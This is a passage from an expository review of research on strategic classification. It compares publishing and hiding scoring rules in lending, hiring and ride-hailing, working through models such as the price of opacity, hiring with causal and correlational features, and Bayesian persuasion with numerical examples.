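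On average, hiding either rule made it more accurate, so the price of opacity, as Ghalme and colleagues define it, was negative. However, participants had little chance to learn a hidden rule. They faced it for a week at a time, for a few dollars, and the researchers made sure that nobody got a hidden rule after seeing the published one. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months and much more to gain. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the first weeks of a secret rule than about how long it will stay secret.

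### Telling people their score

A designer can also tell people their scores without explaining how the scoring works. Bauer and Gill (2023) tested the effect of this in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* on 566 people recruited online to play borrowers in an investment game. An investor has 10 units of money, worth 10 US cents each, and can keep them or hand them to the borrower. If the investor hands them over, they triple to 30, and the borrower chooses how many to return.

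Before the game, participants filled in a questionnaire without knowing what it was for. A machine-learning model used 12 of their characteristics to predict whether they would return more than 10 units, in which case the investor would gain from investing. The model had been right 63% of the time on test data. One group heard nothing about a prediction and returned 12.15 units on average. The other four groups learned that either the model or human experts had made a prediction about them, and whether the investor had seen it. Before learning their own prediction, they said how much they would return under each possible one.

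| Source of prediction | Did the investor see it? | Returned if predicted to return more than 10 | Returned if predicted to return 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Algorithm | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

When the investor had seen the algorithm's prediction, favourable predictions raised repayment by 11% and unfavourable ones lowered it by 25%. The effect came mainly from incorrect predictions. People whom a survey classed as inclined to return favours gave back 31% less if the algorithm labelled them selfish, and selfish people gave back 32% more if it labelled them generous. Correct predictions had no significant effect. Disclosure therefore made the algorithm look better than it was, with accuracy 19% higher than in the group that was told nothing.

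Bauer and Gill explain this by what borrowers thought the investor expected. A prediction gave borrowers a reference point, and an investor who went ahead despite a bad one gave them an excuse to return less. These borrowers thought the investor expected only 5.8 units back, compared with 12.6 when there was no prediction. They lowered their guess almost as much when the prediction came from experts rather than a machine, but they didn't return less as a result. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers thought it was kinder to ignore an expert than a machine, and wanted to repay that kindness.

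This experiment disclosed a score rather than a rule. Participants had already answered the questionnaire, so they couldn't game the prediction. Disclosure instead changed the behaviour that the score was meant to predict, which Hardt and colleagues and most later models treat as fixed. A lender that tells approved borrowers their scores could therefore change who repays, even if nobody manipulates anything. The size of the effect in real lending is hard to guess, since borrowers in the experiment could keep the money without penalty. Asking participants about both predictions side by side may also have made their responses differ more than they otherwise would.

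### Simulated drivers

An EU directive that member states must put into national law by December 2026 requires ride-hailing platforms to tell drivers the main parameters of the platforms' automated decisions. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) studies this disclosure using simulated drivers instead of human subjects. The simulated drivers let a language model read the information and decide for them.

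Wang and Fielbaum simulated a platform that offers idle drivers money to move to another zone. A reactive rule directs drivers to zones where passengers have just gone unserved, and an anticipatory rule directs them to zones where the platform forecasts demand. Each driver is a language-model agent whose only goal is its own net income. All agents see the state of the market, and in some runs they also get the rules in plain language, in as much detail as the directive requires. Wang and Fielbaum ran the simulation in a small market with ten drivers and three zones, where they could calculate the best possible result, and in a model of Manhattan with 500 drivers and 29 zones. They tried two language models in the small market, and disclosure had effects in the same direction with both.

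In Manhattan, disclosure cut the share of offers that drivers declined from about 80% to 25% under both rules. It cost the platform 3.7% of its profit under the reactive rule and nothing under the anticipatory one. With the anticipatory rule disclosed, driver income, platform profit and the share of passengers served were all about 10–12% higher with self-interested drivers than with drivers who obeyed every instruction. When only some drivers used an AI agent, those drivers mostly took fares from the obedient drivers under the reactive rule, but under the anticipatory rule they served passengers who would otherwise have gone without a ride.

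Disclosure brought more cooperation here but more gaming in Kenya, probably because the two sides' interests were more closely aligned here. A driver who understands why the platform wants her elsewhere may find that going there pays her too, whereas an unqualified loan applicant who understands the lender's rule still wants a loan that the lender doesn't want to give.

The simulation lets a researcher run the same city twice and change only what drivers know, which would be very hard to do with a real platform. Its results also apply to drivers who hand their decisions to a language model, which is what Wang and Fielbaum say their agents represent. They did not try to imitate human drivers, and the results don't show whether people would read the disclosure, understand it or believe it. In focus groups in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues found that people had trouble with decimals, so they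 rewrote their rules as a number of shillings per ten texts. The simulated drivers also have no memory, so they can't learn from experience or agree on a joint strategy over time, as real Uber drivers have done by logging off together to push up fares.

### The missing tests of partial disclosure

Very few experiments vary what real people know about a scoring rule. In 2025, Björkegren and colleagues knew of no other work that had built rules to withstand gaming and tested them on people who were really gaming. Wang and Fielbaum found that earlier field studies observed drivers without varying what they knew about the platform's rules. Researchers have also run computer experiments on loan and employment data, where a program calculates how users respond.

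Tests of partial disclosure on real people are even rarer, and none of these experiments tested it. The Kenyan participants saw either the whole formula or none of it, though even those who saw none of it were told which trait the rule was meant to detect. Nobody in these studies was told which features counted but not how much, or was given a list of possible rules that included the real one. The Kenyan experiment could have tested the first of these by telling one more group that calls and texts mattered, but not how much each counted.

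## Hiring with a published or a secret algorithm

People in the Kenyan experiment did not become richer or more intelligent by changing how they used their phones. Job applicants who learn what a firm wants, however, may become better at the job, for instance by earning a degree. Wang and colleagues modelled a firm whose published rule leads to both gaming and improvement. They found that publishing the rule can raise the firm's profit even if every applicant games it.

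### The firm, the applicants and the two features

Each applicant is either talented or not, and the firm can't tell which. It sees two features, each of which an applicant either has or lacks. One is causal, meaning that it makes a person more productive, as a relevant degree might. The other is correlational, meaning that talented people are more likely to have it but it doesn't make them more productive. *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022), Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, gives wearing glasses as an example of a correlational feature.

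Everyone knows that the degree counts. If the rule is secret, applicants also know that the firm uses some correlational feature and how well it predicts talent, but not which feature it is. If the firm reveals that it looks for glasses, anyone can put on a pair for almost nothing.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Share of applicants who are talented | 0.5 |
| λ | Share of talented applicants who wear glasses, and of the others who don't | 0.8 |
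| R | Wage | 1 |
| α | What talent adds to a worker's output | 1.6 |
| β | What the degree adds to a worker's output | 0.5 |
| C_H, C_L | Cost of the degree to a talented applicant and to a less talented one | varies, with C_H < C_L |

A worker with neither talent nor a degree produces nothing. The firm earns each hire's output minus the wage. An applicant's payoff is the wage times her chance of getting the job, minus the cost of the degree if she earns one. The profits and payoffs below are averages over all applicants, including those the firm rejects.

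Wang and colleagues assume that 0 < β < R < α, so the firm would like to hire every talented applicant and nobody else. They also limit α and β to values at which an applicant's glasses can affect the firm's hiring decision. In the example, applicants without a degree would produce 0.8 on average, which doesn't cover the wage, but those with glasses would produce 1.28. If everyone had a degree, applicants would produce 1.3 on average, but those without glasses would produce only 0.82.

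### How publishing can raise profit

Suppose the degree costs talented applicants 0.5 and the others 1.2. If the rule is secret and nobody earns the degree, the firm hires everyone who wears glasses, which is half of the applicants. It earns 0.28 per hire, or 0.14 per applicant.

A talented applicant then has an 80% chance of the job. If the firm takes a degree as a sign of talent, earning one would make the job certain, a gain of 0.2 to her, but she would give up 0.5 to earn it. A less talented applicant would gain 0.8 and give up 1.2, so nobody earns the degree.

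If the firm publishes its rule, everyone puts on glasses, so glasses no longer help predict talent. The firm can't tell applicants without a degree apart, and on average they aren't worth the wage, so it hires none of them. A degree now guarantees a job. It costs talented applicants 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1, but would cost the others more than the wage. Only the talented therefore earn the degree, and the firm hires exactly those applicants. Each produces 2.1, which gives the firm a profit of 0.55 per applicant. Strategic accuracy rises from 80% to 100%, even though the firm has lost one of its two predictors.

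If the degree costs the less talented 0.9 instead of 1.2, they earn it too. The firm can no longer tell applicants apart, but it hires everyone because the average applicant now produces 1.3. Accuracy falls to 50%, yet profit is 0.30, about twice what it was under secrecy.

This second gain depends on how many people the firm can hire. The average worker it hires produces only slightly more than before (1.3 instead of 1.28), but it hires twice as many. If the firm had jobs for only half of these applicants, it would make 0.15, although a shortage of jobs would also change who finds the degree worth earning.

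### Which costs favour publishing

The next table applies Wang and colleagues' payoffs to the example. In the last two columns, the first figure is for a secret rule and the second is for a published one.

| Cost to talented / others | Who earns the degree if the rule is secret | Who earns it if published | Firm's profit | Applicants' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 / 0.15 | Everyone | Everyone | 0.39 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.90 |
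| 0.1 / 0.6 | The talented and 55% of the others | Everyone | 0.41 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.65 |
| 0.1 / 1.2 | The talented | The talented | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.45 → 0.45 |
| 0.5 / 0.9 | Nobody | Everyone | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.30 |
| 0.5 / 1.2 | Nobody | The talented | 0.14 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.25 |
| 1.1 / 1.2 | Nobody | Nobody | 0.14 → 0 | 0.50 → 0 |

The employer benefits from publishing the algorithm when the hidden feature has been discouraging people from earning the degree. In the example, this happens if the degree costs talented applicants between 0.2 and 1 and the others at least 0.8. The lower limits, (1 − λ)R and λR respectively, are what each group would gain from a degree, given its existing chance of a job. Publishing leads everyone to earn the degree if the others' cost is below 1, but only the talented if it is above 1.

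The firm prefers secrecy if the degree is easy for talented applicants to earn and feasible for the others, as in the first two rows. Talented applicants earn it anyway, so publishing would only make the firm lose the information in the glasses. The firm also prefers secrecy if the degree is too hard for everyone to earn, because publishing would leave it with nobody worth hiring. When publishing would lead everyone to earn the degree, as in the fourth row, the firm gains from publishing only if the degree adds more than 0.34 to output.

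Applicants tend to want the opposite. In the fourth and fifth rows, talented applicants can rely on their glasses while the rule is secret, and their average payoff is 0.8. Publishing the rule gets all of them hired, but they must pay 0.5 for the degree, so their payoff falls to 0.5. The less talented lose their one-in-five chance of being hired without paying for a degree. In the first two rows, publishing gets more applicants hired at little cost to them, including many the firm would rather turn away.

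Wang and colleagues also say both sides can gain from publishing when the degree costs talented applicants at least 0.2 and the others less than 0.8. But they compare publishing with a secret-rule outcome that isn't stable, in which some talented applicants earn the degree and none of the others do. If the degree costs talented applicants 0.5 and the others 0.6, for example, a less talented applicant would get 0.125 on average without it and 0.4 with it, so she would earn it too. The claim that both sides gain therefore needs a different argument.

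The table also bears on a dispute among legal scholars over whether gaming justifies secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argued that blanket claims that disclosure leads to gaming are overblown. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns against taking such claims at face value, since they can protect corporate conduct that harms the public. In the second row, a firm that objected to publishing because of gaming would be right about its own interests. It would lose 0.11 per applicant by publishing, but applicants would gain 0.25.

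*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* also doesn't count it as gaming when people use what they know about a rule to avoid an unjustified rejection. By that definition, a talented applicant who puts on glasses isn't gaming. One in five talented applicants has no glasses, and the secret rule rejects all of that fifth in the last three rows.

### Why better data can favour publishing

A better predictor gives talented applicants less reason to earn the degree, so a firm with a very good hidden predictor does not necessarily have the most to lose by revealing it.

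Suppose the degree costs talented applicants 0.25 and the others 1.2. If λ is 0.7, a talented applicant has a 70% chance of getting the job with her glasses alone. The degree is then worth 0.3 to her, which is more than the 0.25 it costs, so she earns it. The firm makes 0.55 whether or not it publishes the algorithm. If λ rises to 0.8, the degree is worth only 0.2 to her, so she stops earning it when the algorithm is secret. The firm then makes 0.14 if it keeps the algorithm secret and 0.55 if it publishes.

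When publishing would lead everyone to earn the degree, better data instead make publishing less attractive. If λ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the firm earns 0.22 instead of 0.14 with the secret rule, and the degree has to add 0.42 to output before publishing is more profitable. A larger share of talented applicants makes publishing more attractive in this case, because the firm hires fewer unsuitable people when it hires everyone. If 55% of applicants are talented and λ is 0.8, the degree needs to add only 0.29.

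### More than one outcome under secrecy

The gains in the table depend on what applicants expect the firm to do with a secret rule. With costs of 0.5 and 1.2, applicants might expect the firm to hire only people with degrees. Talented applicants would then earn the degree, and the firm would have no reason to hire anyone without it. This is also an equilibrium, in which the firm makes 0.55 without publishing its rule. With costs of 0.5 and 0.9, another equilibrium under secrecy gives the firm 0.41, more than the 0.30 it would make by publishing.

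Wang's 2024 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Economics*, includes a later version of the hiring paper. In it, Wang chooses the equilibrium in which nobody earns the degree. Wang's reasons are that applicants move first and that both groups do better in this equilibrium. Yet the dissertation also calls applicants "many uncoordinated agents" when explaining why they can't act as a Stackelberg leader. If they can't coordinate, it isn't clear how they would settle on the equilibrium that suits them best. Wang recommends that firms predict the effect of publishing by checking past hiring data to see whether talented applicants are neglecting the degree.

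### Publishing without a binding promise

In the main model, publishing tells applicants which features count but doesn't bind the firm to a hiring rule, so the firm gets no first-mover advantage. The firm gains from publishing because applicants, who all game the correlational feature, also improve the causal one. In Frankel and Kartik's model, by contrast, the benefit comes from reducing gaming.

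Wang's dissertation then lets the firm commit to a hiring rule. If a degree costs talented applicants 0.5 and less talented ones 0.9, the firm can promise to hire 90% of applicants with degrees and nobody else. A less talented applicant would pay 0.9 for an expected wage of 0.9, so she has no reason to earn the degree, while a talented one still gains 0.4. The firm now hires only talented people and makes about 0.50 instead of 0.30, but applicants' average payoff falls from 0.30 to 0.20. To keep its promise, the firm has to reject a tenth of the people with degrees even though it knows they are talented.

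Commitment makes publishing more profitable than secrecy at more cost levels, but not at every level. With costs of 0.1 and 0.6, publishing with the same kind of commitment yields 0.33, while secrecy yields 0.41.

### Disclosing less than everything

Publishing works in this model because it makes the glasses useless to the firm. If the firm could prove that it had stopped looking at glasses, it would get the same result without revealing anything. But just saying so wouldn't be convincing, because a firm with a secret predictor is tempted to use it.

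In the model, the firm can only reveal the feature completely or not at all, but a hint could be enough. Suppose a hint raises the share of less talented applicants who wear glasses from 20% to 50%, while the share among talented applicants stays at 80%. People with glasses and no degree would produce 0.98 on average, just under the wage, so the firm would stop hiring them. With costs of 0.5 and 1.2, talented applicants would earn the degree, and the firm would make the same 0.55 as under full disclosure.

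### Real features and real applicants

Treating one feature as purely causal and the other as purely correlational is convenient, but it is a strong assumption. Wang contrasts it with Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2019 work on features such as exam scores, which people can raise by studying or by cheating. If a forged degree is cheaper than a real one, publishing the algorithm may lead applicants to buy forgeries. Publishing redirects effort usefully only if the firm has a causal feature that is hard to fake.

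The result also depends on treating the degree as all or nothing. When a degree costs talented applicants 0.5 and the less talented 0.9, the less talented get one too, and the firm can't tell the groups apart. If applicants could choose how much education to get, at a proportional cost, the talented could get 12% more than the degree requires. That would cost them 0.56 but would cost the less talented slightly more than the wage, so the less talented wouldn't copy them and the firm could tell the groups apart.

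The dissertation relaxes some of the other assumptions. If gaming the correlational feature takes effort, Wang finds that publishing is at least as profitable as when it takes none, because some applicants won't bother. Publishing also looks better if the firm can set the wage, since talented applicants will earn the degree for lower pay once they have no other way to stand out. This assumes that paying people less doesn't make them less productive, and the model has no rival employers who could offer them more.

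Applicants may also misjudge λ, the predictive power of the hidden feature. Wang finds that if they underestimate it, publishing can still benefit the firm, but at fewer combinations of costs. For example, when the degree costs talented applicants 0.25 and the others 1.2, talented applicants who think λ is 0.7 will earn the degree even if λ is really 0.8, so the firm has nothing to gain by publishing. If applicants overestimate λ, they rely too much on the hidden feature, and publishing becomes more valuable. In Kenya, participants seem to have guessed wrongly about the hidden income rule, so a firm can't assume that applicants know how much its secret data reveal.

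## What a designer loses by hiding a classifier

Real loan applicants usually know much less about a secret rule than the applicants in the hiring model do, and have to infer it from limited evidence, such as which of their friends got a loan. Ghalme and colleagues showed that even when applicants guess a hidden rule almost correctly, it can work much worse than it would if they knew it.

### Guessing a rule from other people's results

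In one model, the designer trains a classifier h that would perform well if everyone could see it, and then hides it. Each user sees the features of m other people and whether h accepts them. She fits her own estimate ĥ to these examples and changes her features in whatever way would be best for her if ĥ were the real classifier. The designer, who doesn't know ĥ, then applies h to her new features.

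Write err(h, ĥ) for the share of people the designer misclassifies when it uses h and users respond to ĥ. In this notation, the price of opacity is

err(h, ĥ) − err(h, h).

If this is positive, the designer would make fewer mistakes by publishing the same rule.

The disagreement set contains everyone whom h and ĥ classify differently based on their original features. It is small if users have estimated the rule well. The enlargement set contains everyone whose final decision from h depends on whether they respond to ĥ or to h. It can be much larger, because users who change their features stop as soon as they think they have done enough. They end up at the edge of the region that ĥ accepts, where h and ĥ are most likely to disagree. A user can therefore start far from the disagreement set and move into it.

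### When the price must be positive

If a user responds to ĥ and ends up at a point that h accepts, she would also have been accepted if she had known h, because she was willing to move to that point. The enlargement set therefore contains only users whom h accepts when they can see it and rejects when they can't.

Let a be the share of the population who are in the enlargement set and qualified, and b the share who are in it and unqualified. Hiding the rule creates a mistake for everyone counted in a and corrects one for everyone counted in b, so

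price of opacity = a − b = (a + b) − 2b.

The people counted in b are unqualified, and the published rule accepts them, so b can't be larger than the published rule's total error. This gives

price of opacity ≥ (share of people in the enlargement set) − 2 err(h, h).

The price is therefore positive whenever the enlargement set contains more than twice as many people as the published rule misclassifies. It may also be positive when the set is smaller, if most of the people in it are qualified.

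The published rule's error has two parts, the error of the best available rule and the extra error that comes from training on limited data. More training data reduces the extra error, which leaves fewer mistakes that secrecy could correct, so a designer with a well-trained rule can lose more by hiding it. But the designer can't check the condition without knowing what users believe the rule to be, because the enlargement set depends on that belief, ĥ.

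### Guessing slightly low and slightly high

Suppose scores follow a standard normal distribution, and people at 0 or above are qualified. Being accepted rather than rejected raises a user's utility by 2, and each point she adds to her score lowers it by 1. The best threshold is then 2. If the lender publishes it, everyone who starts between 0 and 2 raises their score to 2, nobody below 0 gains by doing so, and the lender makes no mistakes.

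Now suppose the lender hides the threshold and users believe it is 1.9. The two thresholds give different results only for people between 1.9 and 2, who make up 0.6% of the population. But everyone who starts between −0.1 and 1.9 climbs to 1.9 and stops there, so the lender rejects them all. It also rejects people who start between 1.9 and 2, who stay put because they think they have already passed. The lender therefore wrongly rejects everyone who started between 0 and 2, which is about 48% of the population and 95% of qualified people. Nearly all of them also put effort into climbing without being accepted.

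If users believe the threshold is 2.1, everyone who starts above 0.1 climbs to at least 2.1 and is accepted. The lender wrongly rejects only the people who start between 0 and 0.1, about 4% of the population, because they think the climb is not quite worth it.

| What users believe the threshold is | People on whom the two rules disagree | People wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.6% | 48% |
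| 1.99 | 0.05% | 48% |
| 2 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 2.01 | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 2.1 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 34% |

If users underestimate the threshold even slightly, everyone who raises their score to meet it falls just short. An overestimate discourages only the people for whom the effort was barely worthwhile, and leads the others to do a little more than they need to. The harm from overestimating shrinks to zero as estimates improve, while the harm from underestimating stays the same. Users would have to guess two points too high to do as much harm as they do by guessing 0.01 too low.

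Because the published rule makes no mistakes here, the price of opacity equals the share of people in the enlargement set. Hiding the rule creates mistakes only for qualified people, so the price can't exceed one half when half of people are qualified. Ghalme and colleagues assume that half are qualified, so they are wrong to say that the price can come arbitrarily close to 1 in this kind of normal population if scores are tightly clustered. The price could approach 1 if almost everyone were qualified.

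### Experiments with simulated borrowers

Ghalme and colleagues simulated the same population. They trained the lender's rule on 4,000 people and gave each of 1,000 others a separate set of 4 to 4,096 examples. With very few examples, the price of opacity was about 0.5, which means the lender rejected almost every qualified person. The price levelled off near 0.3 at about 100 examples, even though the users' estimates were nearly perfect from about 30 on.

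The difference between guessing low and guessing high probably explains both numbers. Only 2.3% of people start above 2, so a user with few examples is likely to see one accepted person slightly above the threshold and a few rejected people well below it. If she draws the line halfway between them, it will be too low. With more examples, users guess low about as often as they guess high. If half of them guess very slightly low, the price of opacity is about 0.24. In another test with a single feature, Ghalme and colleagues found a price of about 0.35 roughly half the time and zero otherwise. With two or more features, the price was high much more consistently.

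They also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The lender's rule used six features that borrowers could change, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. A borrower counted as qualified if Prosper had graded the request B or better. An ordinary classifier was right 84% of the time when nobody changed their features, and Hardt and colleagues' algorithm did about as well when borrowers gamed a published rule.

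Hiding that rule reduced its accuracy by about 9 percentage points when borrowers had few examples. It then performed as badly as if no borrower had responded, because it has a high threshold that qualified borrowers are expected to reach by changing their features. Even with 4,096 examples per borrower, hiding it reduced accuracy by about 4 points. Borrowers with 128 examples often changed their features in seemingly arbitrary directions. With 1,024, most moved in the right direction, but many did not move far enough.

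Secrecy did the most harm to borrowers who had little information. The hidden rule rejected about half of the qualified borrowers who had very few examples and whom the published rule would have accepted. In a real market, people with few contacts would have this little information. Ghalme and colleagues illustrated this with Prosper's social network, assuming that borrowers could see the results of their friends and of their friends' friends. One woman would have got a loan without changing anything, but most of her contacts had been turned down, so she made changes she didn't need. Another would also have got a loan as she was, but only one of her contacts had been approved, and she changed her features in a way that lost her the loan. Groups can also differ in how much they learn about a rule.

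Borrowers' responses in this study were simulated, not observed. The labels were Prosper's own risk grades, not records of who repaid. The examples also showed people's features before any gaming. In a market where earlier applicants had already raised their scores to the true threshold, a newcomer could safely copy the lowest accepted score, at least if there were only one score to raise.

The simulated borrowers also stopped where they thought the line was, though a sensible person might leave a margin. In the example where users believe the threshold is 1.9, suppose those who climb go up to 0.2 further, without spending more than 2 in total. Every qualified person who climbs is then accepted, and the lender wrongly rejects only the 0.6% who start between 1.9 and 2 and see no need to move. Ghalme and colleagues tried such margins on the Prosper data and found them less effective. With six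 features, going further doesn't help a borrower who is moving in the wrong direction. To close the gap, borrowers needed about 1,000 examples each and a margin worth a tenth of the most they would spend.

### When hiding the rule helps

The price of opacity can also be negative. Suppose the lender in the example ignores gaming and sets its threshold at 0. If it publishes the threshold, everyone between −2 and 0 moves up to 0, and the lender wrongly accepts 48% of the population. If it hides the threshold and users believe it is −0.1, those who game stop just short of 0, and the lender classifies everyone correctly. Hiding the threshold can therefore reduce errors when the designer has not allowed for gaming, but it can increase them when the designer has already raised the threshold to allow for it, as with the threshold of 2.

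Ghalme and colleagues found that when they drew scores from two overlapping normal distributions, hiding the classifier led to fewer errors than publishing it, no matter how many examples users had. They also point out that a designer who ignores gaming and hides the classifier can sometimes do better than one who publishes the best possible classifier.

The rules in the Kenyan experiment also worked better when hidden, but they set payments. A participant who slightly misjudged the rate for phone calls would make slightly too many or too few, and her payment would be slightly off. The large losses in Ghalme and colleagues' model come from all-or-nothing decisions.

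Everything so far compares hiding and publishing the same rule, but a designer who can predict what users will believe can choose a better rule to hide. If users will believe the threshold is 1.9 whatever the lender does, the lender can set it at 1.9. The lender then wrongly accepts the 4% of people who start between −0.1 and 0, which is much better than wrongly rejecting 48%.

Ghalme and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the designer knows which estimate users will form for every rule it might choose, it can work out how the people in its training data would respond to each rule and pick the one with the fewest errors. With enough data, it can get as close as it likes to the best rule in its class, just as in ordinary strategic classification. The best rule given users' beliefs may still be worse than the best published one, as in the 4% example. Ghalme and colleagues consider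 it unrealistic for a designer to know this much, and argue that hiding the rule also makes it harder for the designer to know how people will react.

### An earlier price of transparency

Five years earlier, *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) measured what a designer loses by publishing a rule. It defines the price of transparency as the designer's error when the rule is public divided by the designer's error when the rule is secret. The paper assumes that users report their data truthfully if the rule is secret, so in its model transparency can never reduce the designer's error, and the price is always at least 1.

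One of their examples is a professor writing a reference for a student. She wants the hiring committee to think the student is somewhat better than he is, but not so much better that she loses credibility. The committee knows how much professors tend to exaggerate and discounts their letters accordingly. The user moves first, unlike in Hardt and colleagues' game, by committing to a way of reporting, and no report directly lowers her payoff.

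In the model, the user has a trait X and wants the designer to believe it is X + Θ. She reports X + αΘ, where α depends on how much the bias Θ varies and how it is related to X. If Θ and X vary equally and are unrelated, α is about 0.62. The designer estimates X from the report and sorts people into a fixed number of groups, each representing a value of X. The designer's error is the average squared difference between a person's trait and the value for her group.

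The formula gives a price of about 1.5 with two groups and about 8.7 with eight. The price rises mainly because the truthful designer's error, which is the denominator, is very small with eight groups. In absolute terms, the added error with eight groups is only about one and a half times as large as with two, so the higher price does not mean that transparency does nearly six times as much harm.

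Ghalme and colleagues assume instead that people keep gaming a hidden rule, which is why they can get the opposite answer. The Kenyan participants seem to have gamed the hidden rule for phone activity, which fits this assumption better than the assumption that people report truthfully.

### Users who misread a published rule

The price of opacity is also defined by assuming that users respond perfectly to a rule they can see. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that they often don't. If they did, credit scores would bunch at the cut-offs that lenders use, with a gap just below. Many lenders used a cut-off of 620 for their best rates, but FICO scores from 2003 were smoothly distributed. This evidence is only suggestive, because lenders may also have used other cut-offs and other data. The paper also points out that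 the Kenyan participants who could see the formula responded by very different amounts.

Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore suppose that each user responds to the true rule plus her own random noise, which may come from a hidden rule, a confusing explanation or imperfect control over her features. They prove that when each user has a single score and the effort of changing it equals the distance moved, the most accurate threshold puts a lower social burden on qualified people than it would if everyone responded perfectly.

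In the standard normal example, a threshold of 2 classifies everyone correctly only if users hit it exactly. Even with a tiny amount of noise, it misclassifies about 24% of people, since half of those who climb fall just short. If users misread the threshold by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold of 2 misclassifies about 31%. A threshold of 0 misclassifies about 22% under the same noise, and qualified people don't have to climb at all.

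A designer who expects people to misunderstand the rule, whether it is hidden or published, shouldn't use the one that would work best if users were perfectly informed. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest asking a sample of users what they think the rule is and estimating the noise from their answers, which the designer could do without first trying out a bad rule on everyone.

Jagadeesan and colleagues' model also affects whether a designer who keeps refitting its rule ever settles on one. In the loan example with perfect responses, refitting could settle at any threshold from 2.5 to 3. They prove, for a similar single-score model, that it never settles if even a small random share of users never change their features. Everyone else who was just below the threshold has climbed to it, so the designer can lower the threshold and admit some qualified people who didn't move, without letting in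 anyone who games. But users then respond to the lower threshold, and the designer has to raise it again. If users' perceptions are noisy, some people always remain just below the threshold, and refitting can again settle.

### Catching fakes and copying neighbours

A bank that wants to explain its decisions could also look for false information instead of hiding its threshold. Barsotti, Koçer and Santos (2022), in *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification*, simulated 100 people applying to a bank. Each has a real feature, such as income, and an observable one, such as declared income. The bank gives rejected applicants exact or noisy feedback about its threshold. They can then raise their real income or, more easily, declare a higher one.

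If someone overstates a feature by f, on a scale from 0 to 1, the bank catches them with probability f^(1/φ), where φ measures how good the bank is at detection. For an overstatement of 0.2, the chance is under 1% if φ is 1/3, 20% if φ is 1, and 58% if φ is 3. People who get caught lose the loan and pay a penalty.

When detection was poor, exact feedback led the bank to accept more unqualified people than noisy feedback did. With exact feedback, people near the threshold faked just enough to pass. With noisy feedback, some thought the threshold was out of reach and gave up, and others faked too little. When detection was good, the bank accepted hardly any extra unqualified people under exact feedback.

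This is compatible with a positive price of opacity. Ghalme and colleagues count all mistakes, whereas Barsotti and colleagues focus on the number of unqualified people who get in. Secrecy should reduce that number, because it can only turn acceptances into rejections. Barsotti and colleagues' comparison of exact and noisy feedback leaves out how many qualified people the noise keeps out, which is also part of the price of opacity.

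Barsotti and colleagues also let some people imitate others. Unlike Ghalme and colleagues' users, who look at their friends' results to work out the rule, these imitators copy what other people do. Each mixes her own best response with the average change made by a random sample of people who don't imitate. Imitation reduced false acceptances because people close to the threshold copied others who were too far away to try, so they faked less and fell short. People far from the threshold copied a little faking, but not enough to pass.

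The bank in this simulation never updates its rule, but in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025), lenders and borrowers adapt to each other as more successful strategies spread. When half of the borrowers were creditworthy and moderate lenders couldn't detect faking, all lenders became strict from every starting point, creditworthy borrowers spent extra to meet the higher standard, and the others kept faking. When moderate lenders caught every fake, 96% of starting points led to a state where lenders were moderate, creditworthy borrowers spent nothing extra, and the rest made real improvements. Couto and colleagues consider perfect detection a strong assumption. They also tried having strict lenders tell rejected borrowers how to qualify, while still catching any who faked. From most starting points, the less creditworthy borrowers then improved,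 but the creditworthy ones still had to spend extra to meet the higher standard.

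## Recommending actions instead of revealing the rule

Ghalme and colleagues compare publishing a rule with hiding it. A lender can also keep its rule secret and tell each applicant what to do, for example to pay off a credit card before applying again. Applicants must then decide whether to follow the advice, knowing that the lender has its own reasons for giving it.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how to choose such advice. Before learning the state of the world, a sender commits to a signalling policy, a plan for which message to send in each state. The receiver knows the policy, sees the message, updates her beliefs correctly and does what is best for her.

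### A bank that wants applicants to save

Suppose a bank wants loan applicants to build up savings, and is about to train a new rule. The bank and the applicants agree that there is a 40% chance that savings will turn a rejection into an acceptance under the new rule, and a 60% chance that they will make no difference. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and saving costs her 0.5.

If the bank says nothing, saving brings an applicant 0.4 on average, less than its cost of 0.5, so nobody saves. If the bank publishes the rule, applicants save only when the rule rewards it, which is 40% of the time, and they gain 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 on average.

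The bank can do better for itself by announcing that it will always recommend saving if the rule rewards saving, and will recommend it two thirds of the time if the rule doesn't. Applicants then hear the recommendation with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.8. An applicant who hears it believes there is a 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 probability that the rule rewards saving, so the expected benefit of saving exactly equals its cost. If she follows advice when she is indifferent, she saves.

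| What the bank does | How often applicants save | Their average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Publishes the rule | 40% | 0.2 |
| Recommends saving a third of the time when it doesn't count | 60% | 0.1 |
| Recommends saving two thirds of the time when it doesn't count | 80% | 0 |

All the extra saving happens when it doesn't help applicants, so the bank gains by making them worse off. At two thirds, applicants lose the entire 0.2 they would gain from full disclosure. The bank can't go above two thirds, because the posterior would fall below 0.5 and applicants would ignore the advice.

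Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has the same structure. A judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so 3 times in 7 when he is innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to get convictions.

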